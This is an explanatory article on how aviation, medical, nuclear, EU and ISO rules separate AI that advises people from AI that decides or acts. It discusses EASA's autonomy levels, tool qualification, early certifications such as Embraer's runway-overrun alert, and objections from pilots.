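| Hardest part of applying it | Predicting what a dose will do | Detecting people and predicting their movements | Choosing limits that suit the equipment |

All three limits are easy to write down, but the systems differ in how well they can tell whether an action will break them. In the data centre, a thermometer measures almost exactly the quantity being limited. A glucose sensor also measures the right quantity, but the pump has to predict how the patient's body will respond over the next few hours. A car may fail to detect the object it has to keep its distance from.

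More time helps only if someone can use it to undo the mistake or counteract it. An operator who sees the server hall warming up can turn the cooling back up. A patient whose pump has delivered too much insulin can't remove it, but can eat sugar if an alarm wakes them in time, so checking each dose beforehand matters more than the slow onset of harm suggests. In a car there is usually no time for either, and as the Cruise collision showed, the car can choose the wrong fallback because of something it failed to detect.

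## Where do regulators draw the line between support and decision?

Google could move its cooling system from advice to control when its own operators asked for the change. A company that makes aircraft, medical devices or reactor equipment usually needs a regulator's approval, and the evidence it must supply depends on how the regulator classifies the system. Regulators consider how much authority the software has, how serious a failure would be, how long a person has to review the output, and whether anyone checks it independently. They disagree about which matters most.

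### EASA's levels of authority

EASA first considers who has authority over decisions. Its paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities describes four levels of AI, numbered 0 to 3 (EASA, 2026). The agency's latest guidance divides three of these levels further, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that explains the guidance's opening chapters. The examples in the table illustrate the definitions and are not EASA's rulings on particular products.

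| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Software that cleans up recorded sensor data |
| 1A | Sharpens what a person perceives | A camera system that points out nearby aircraft |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action | A cockpit assistant that compares airports for a diversion |
| 2A | Acts automatically to help a person reach a goal, and the person can override it | A taxiing system that the crew monitors and can disconnect |
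| 2B | Shares a goal and an understanding of the situation with a person | A virtual co-pilot that divides tasks with the pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts, while a person at a distance steps in when alerted | A delivery drone whose supervisor responds to alarms |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no person involved | A drone that flies with no supervisor |

The taxiing example comes from Boeing's work with EASA, which Inside Unmanned Systems describes.

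EASA draws its main line within the third stage of the four-stage model, selecting a decision. An AI that recommends a diversion airport is at Level 1. One that selects the airport and changes the route is at Level 2, even if the pilot can cancel the change. If the pilot is too busy to respond, the route changes at Level 2 but not at Level 1. EASA's first roadmap, published in 2020, was less clear about recommendations. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* matched the roadmap's Level 1 to acquiring and analysing information, and Levels 2 and 3 to making decisions and carrying them out.

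The levels describe who is supposed to decide, but a crew that accepts every recommendation has in practice left the decision to the AI. EASA acknowledges in its conference paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations.

EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it classifies AI systems by their authority, then uses safety impact as "an additional criterion" to adjust the evidence it requires. A system with less authority can have a greater safety impact. A collision warning only advises, but its failure can contribute to a fatal accident, whereas software that controls the cabin temperature acts by itself and can do little harm.

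### What EASA has proposed

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They set general standards for Level 1 and Level 2 systems built on learned models. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), they cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics. AI assurance includes learning assurance, which EASA wants in place of line-by-line checks.

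These standards will not bind manufacturers or airlines until a second proposal connects them to the existing rules for each part of aviation. Public comment on the first proposal closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not yet published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

On 3 June 2026 EASA also released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which is non-binding guidance, and took comments until 12 August. It adds Level 3, along with reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. According to mefby, EASA distinguishes symbolic AI from a conventional program in which engineers write every rule. A symbolic system draws inferences from a store of knowledge, so nobody has written down every conclusion it may reach. Software that applies a fixed engine temperature limit is therefore still a conventional program, while a program that infers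 that the engine should be shut down needs the new kind of evidence.

#### Monitors and fallbacks

EASA does not demand a monitor around every learned model. The previous edition of its concept paper, published in 2024 for Levels 1 and 2, covers this in a chapter on "AI safety risk mitigation". Developers first judge whether their other evidence leaves too much risk. If it does, they add another layer of protection, such as a monitor on the model's output and a conventional backup.

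Proposed Issue 03 makes this layer more important, because at Level 3 there may be nobody watching. One of the two substitutes mefby describes for continuous human monitoring is remote oversight, in which a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. If that person needs 20 seconds to understand an alert about a drone flying at 20 m/s, the drone travels 400 metres before they can respond, so it needs a backup that can keep it safe for that long. The person also can't help with dangers that the system fails to report.

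Under delegated oversight, an independent system imitates an attentive supervisor. It is similar to the monitor in runtime assurance, and its reliability depends on what it has to detect. A simple rule can check that a drone stays inside its permitted area, but detecting everything a good supervisor would notice probably takes another learned model, which would need the same evidence as the model it monitors.

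### A test based on reliance

EASA applies a different test to the AI tools that approved aviation organisations use in their own work, for example to inspect parts or prepare documents. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification, which is formal evidence that it is fit for its purpose. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without that check, the organisation must qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. Aviation's DO-178C standard already has a similar rule for ordinary software tools. Developers must qualify a tool that replaces or reduces a required step if nobody verifies its output.

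Suppose a tool examines 10,000 photographs of fan blades and marks 300 as possibly cracked. An inspector who looks only at those 300 is relying on the tool for the other 9,700. If the tool were not qualified, the inspector would have to examine all 10,000. The tool would then save no time, though it might still catch a crack that the inspector misses.

The exemption is most useful when checking an answer is easier than finding it. Xcert AI, a finalist in a contest that EASA ran in September, helps engineers work through certification requirements. An engineer can quickly confirm that a requirement on the tool's list applies to the aircraft, but has to go through the rules again to confirm that the tool has left nothing out.

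Read strictly, "independently" would also require inspectors to record their own finding before they see the tool's. Radiologists searched less of an image when the AI had marked nothing, and a blade inspector who sees the tool's result first may do the same. EASA's paper does not go into this much detail, but the tool test is better than the levels at identifying what protects passengers, because it depends on whether anyone has actually checked rather than on who is supposed to decide.

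### The first approvals

At least one regulator has approved an airborne system that uses neural networks. In December 2025, Brazil's civil aviation agency, ANAC, announced a special condition for an Embraer aircraft. Regulators write special conditions for designs that their existing rules don't cover. The aircraft's Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System (ROAAS) warns pilots if they may not be able to stop on the runway. ANAC classed it as Level 1 because it can't operate the controls.

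Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) explains that crews calculate their landing distance before they arrive, and that ROAAS recalculates it throughout the final approach from the runway's condition and the aircraft's speed, weight, flap setting and braking capacity. An aircraft that touches down at 70 m/s needs about 1,225 metres to stop if it decelerates at 2 m/s², but about 2,040 metres if a wet runway reduces that to 1.2 m/s². The crew can abandon the landing after an early alert or brake harder after a later one.

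The networks are small and no longer learn. According to ANAC's announcement, they are used because they calculate quickly and need little memory. Embraer may therefore have trained them to reproduce a slower conventional calculation, as researchers did with the ACAS Xu tables. If so, engineers could check the networks against the original, which would make them among the easier learned models to certify.

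EASA has very probably approved a learned model, though only one that gives warnings. In July 2026 it approved ROAAS for Embraer's E2 airliners. The manufacturer and function match those of the system ANAC had already approved, and Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, had expected runway-overrun alerts to be among the agency's first AI applications. However, ANAC did not name the aircraft model, and neither Le Journal de l'Aviation nor AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) mentions neural networks.

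Dubois expected traffic detection to come next, but it has taken much longer than its developers hoped. PilotEye, from the Swiss company Daedalean and the American company Avidyne, uses cameras to find other aircraft and alerts the pilot to them. In May 2023, Avidyne was aiming for FAA certification that year (Hughes, *The AI co-pilots set to feature on general aviation aircraft first*, 2023). By June 2025, regulators had completed two of four audits, and the target was the end of 2025 (AIN, *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots*, 2025). That October, AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, said certification was still under way. The developers are seeking assurance level C, the highest that the draft standard ARP6983 covers.

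Regulators are much more willing to give authority to conventional software. On 3 December 2026 Embraer announced that ANAC had certified its automatic take-off system, according to Orient Aviation's *Embraer Auto Takeoff System first to receive regulatory approval* (2026). The system raises the aircraft's nose and flies the first part of the climb. Embraer's announcement describes it as software-driven and does not mention AI. If it contains no learned model, conventional software is allowed to fly an E2 off the runway, while Embraer's neural networks are allowed only to warn the crew of the same type of aircraft during landing. In that case, the kind of evidence available for the software matters as much as the authority it is given.

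### The FAA's approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, mainly distinguishes learned AI, which developers train and then freeze, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. It does not sort AI into levels as EASA does. Test results for learning AI may stop applying because the model can change after it is tested. The roadmap presents AI as a tool and warns against describing it as a person, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and use it. The FAA plans to start with low-risk uses and apply what it learns to riskier ones.

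Under this approach, an AI's authority matters mainly because it changes the effect of a failure. Collins Aerospace's level D network only recommends cruising altitudes. If it changed the altitude by itself, a mistake could do more harm and the FAA would want more evidence. The approach avoids arguments about whether an AI cooperates or collaborates with a pilot, but it makes it harder for developers to predict what the regulator will ask for.

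The FAA's 2024 roadmap still seems to be current. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI for critical engineering work, cites EASA guidance from 2024 and 2026, but for the FAA's assurance of learned systems it cites only the roadmap.

### How rules outside aviation differ

| Rules | What draws the line | What a system gains on the lighter side |
|---|---|---|
| US rules for clinical software | The type of data, and whether a professional can review the basis of the advice | It is not a medical device, so the FDA does not review it |
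| Nuclear regulators' principles | Consequences of failure, then autonomy | Less detailed review |
| EU AI Act | The area of use, and whether the AI materially influences a decision | It avoids most of the duties for high-risk AI |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, for machinery and other equipment | Whether the AI can make automatic decisions in a safety function, or affect one | Fewer safety requirements |
| ISO/PAS 8800 with ISO 26262, for cars | Severity, exposure and whether a driver can prevent the harm | A lower safety level to meet |

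#### Clinical decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosis and treatment as a medical device. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test or sensor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
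3. It supports or advises a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, and so does not have to rely primarily on them.

A program that checks a patient's prescriptions against a published list of dangerous combinations, and shows the list, can meet all four conditions. Software that scores mammograms fails the first condition because it analyses images, even if a radiologist reads the scans carefully afterwards. An automatic insulin pump also fails it, because it analyses a sensor's signal.

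In its guidance on the fourth condition, the FDA counts urgency against an exemption, since a doctor who has to act within minutes has little chance to examine why the software recommended something. The condition is weaker than EASA's tool test in one way, because it only requires that the doctor be able to review the basis for a recommendation, while EASA asks whether somebody has verified the output.

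The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. In the 2022 version, it expected exempt software to offer a list of options. It now doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA, by contrast, want pilots to be given a choice of options every time. The FDA's change makes sense when there is only one reasonable treatment, because adding bad alternatives doesn't help the doctor. But someone has to determine that only one is reasonable, and if the software does this for each patient, it has already made part of the doctor's decision.

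#### Nuclear power

Nuclear regulators give more weight to the severity of a failure. In 2024 the American, British and Canadian regulators published joint principles that sort uses of AI by the consequences of a failure and by the AI's autonomy. A model that suggests which pumps to inspect first has little autonomy and, if the plant keeps its fixed inspections, can do limited harm. A model that decided when to shut down the reactor would have the most autonomy and could do the most harm. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also sets out levels of autonomy in its 2023 strategic plan for AI, which, like EASA's, run from giving people insight to operating without them.

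According to Grosvenor and colleagues, the NRC expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety, as described in a 2024 assessment, but also anticipates autonomous operation in Part 57, its proposed rule for very small reactors. These positions are compatible because a reactor could run without constant human control while its safety depends on equations that engineers can check.

Grosvenor and colleagues work for MSBAI, a company that has built a system in which learned models propose actions, written rules check them and physical models decide. They overstate the case when they write that official guidance "now requires this pattern". As they acknowledge later, their evidence includes a gap assessment, a proposed rule, concept papers, roadmaps and an unfinished standard, and most of these are not binding. EASA, for example, lets developers decide whether a learned model needs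 an extra layer of protection.

#### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the AI's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The article covers both AI that recommends and AI that acts. Oversight must match the AI's risk, autonomy and setting. For one use, identifying people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, the article generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

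The Act separates support from decision earlier, in Article 6. AI in one of the Act's listed sensitive areas can avoid being classed as high-risk if it does not materially influence a decision, for instance because it only prepares material for someone else's assessment or improves work a person has already finished. The second exception rewards the order of work that protected the radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD, who formed their own opinions before the AI's result could affect them.

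An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI, including those in Article 14. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for AI in the listed areas, which include running electricity and water supplies, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

For aircraft, Article 108 of the Act instead changes aviation law so that its rules must take the requirements for high-risk AI into account. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response. Delegating oversight to an automatic monitor may be hard to reconcile with those requirements, because Article 14 calls for oversight by "natural persons". EASA could argue that people exercise oversight when they design and approve the monitor, but with that form of oversight, nobody could stop a particular flight.

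#### Machinery and cars

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that makes protective controls work when somebody's life depends on them, such as the control that stops a press when a worker opens its guard. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts AI in such equipment by how it is involved:

- **A:** The AI is part of the safety function while the machine runs. A1 means that it can make decisions automatically, and A2 that it can't, for instance because it only diagnoses faults.
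- **B:** Engineers use the AI to develop the safety function, with the same division into B1 and B2.
- **C:** The AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- **D:** The AI is separate and can't affect the safety function.

Category C covers a risk that a simple division between advice and control would miss. A learned model may move a robot arm without being part of its emergency stop. But if the model swings the arm towards people ten times as often as the old program did, failures of the emergency stop will cause accidents ten times as often.

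The report adds a second scale, which rates the technology itself by whether existing safety standards cover it fully, cover it with extra measures, or offer no adequate way to show that it is safe. A learned model in the last group is a poor candidate for A1, however useful it is. The report gives only guidance, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set requirements.

ISO/PAS 8800, also published in 2024, extends existing car standards to AI. One of these, ISO 26262, rates each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises, and whether the driver or others nearby could prevent the harm. This last factor, called controllability, depends partly on how much time people have to react. If a lane-departure warning fails, an attentive driver can still steer. If a car brakes hard on a motorway for no reason, the driver behind may have only a second to react.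 The same obstacle-detection network can therefore face different requirements depending on whether the car sounds a warning or brakes. The weak point in this rating is the estimate of what drivers will do. Boeing misjudged how pilots would respond when it designed MCAS.

### Objections from pilots and developers

The pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA think EASA's Level 2 already goes too far. They want the pilot to choose among options and start every action, which rules out AI that makes decisions automatically under a pilot's supervision. One of their reasons is liability. If a pilot and an AI share a decision, it may be unclear who is responsible, and the pilot may act to avoid blame even when another choice would be safer. The associations also consider "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can trace, unsuitable for use on board. Read strictly, this objection would exclude even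 the neural networks in Embraer's runway alert, which leave every decision to the crew.

The argument about liability is the stronger one. The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) likewise warns that the person officially responsible for a decision may have lacked the time, information or controls to influence it. That person can be blamed for a bad outcome but can do little to prevent it. Leaving every decision to the pilot does not solve this problem when there is no time to decide, as F-16 pilots found before they had the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The article proposes that regulators sort decisions into those that software may make, those that a person must confirm, and emergency decisions that software may make and people review afterwards. Regulators would consider how much time is available as well as how important the decision is.

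Others in the industry also worry about loss of skill. Airport Industry-News' *EASA releases research survey on AI ethics in aviation* describes an EASA survey of aviation professionals in which many respondents called for robust regulation and some feared that people's abilities would decline if AI took over their tasks. The levels do little to prevent this decline, because a Level 1 system that pilots use on every flight could weaken their skills more than a Level 2 system they rarely need.

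Developers have reason to complain about delay, as PilotEye's missed dates show. In 2025, Bas Gouverneur of Daedalean told Vertical magazine journalist Scerri that how to certify such tools had been "the big unsolved debate in aviation", and that the company had since worked out a method with EASA and the FAA. The lack of a method was probably one cause of the delay, but building a reliable detector also takes time, and the public record doesn't show how much each contributed. Developers also don't have to wait for the general rules. EASA was already applying its concept papers to individual projects through special conditions in 2023, according to its second roadmap for AI in aviation, and ANAC took the same approach with Embraer.

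Delay can also lead to deaths if the system would have prevented accidents. Suppose pilots fail to see 40% of the aircraft that come dangerously close, and a camera system misses 20%. Even if pilots come to trust the system and overlook 80% of the aircraft it doesn't mark, together they miss 16%, well below the 40% pilots miss alone.

Certification has traditionally counted the harm a system could do by failing and given no credit for the accidents it prevents. In Proposed Issue 03, EASA suggests a credit for "net safety benefit". According to mefby, a system that demonstrably makes flying safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, unless its failure would be catastrophic. Developers could gather some of the evidence in "shadow operations", where the AI runs without affecting the flight. Such trials would show which aircraft the camera system detects, but not whether pilots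 look out of the window less once they have it.

The credit is easiest to justify for warnings. If the system misses a hazard, a pilot who has kept looking is no worse off than without it. A system that steers the aircraft can put it in a danger it would not otherwise have faced, so its developers would have to show that it prevents more collisions than it causes.
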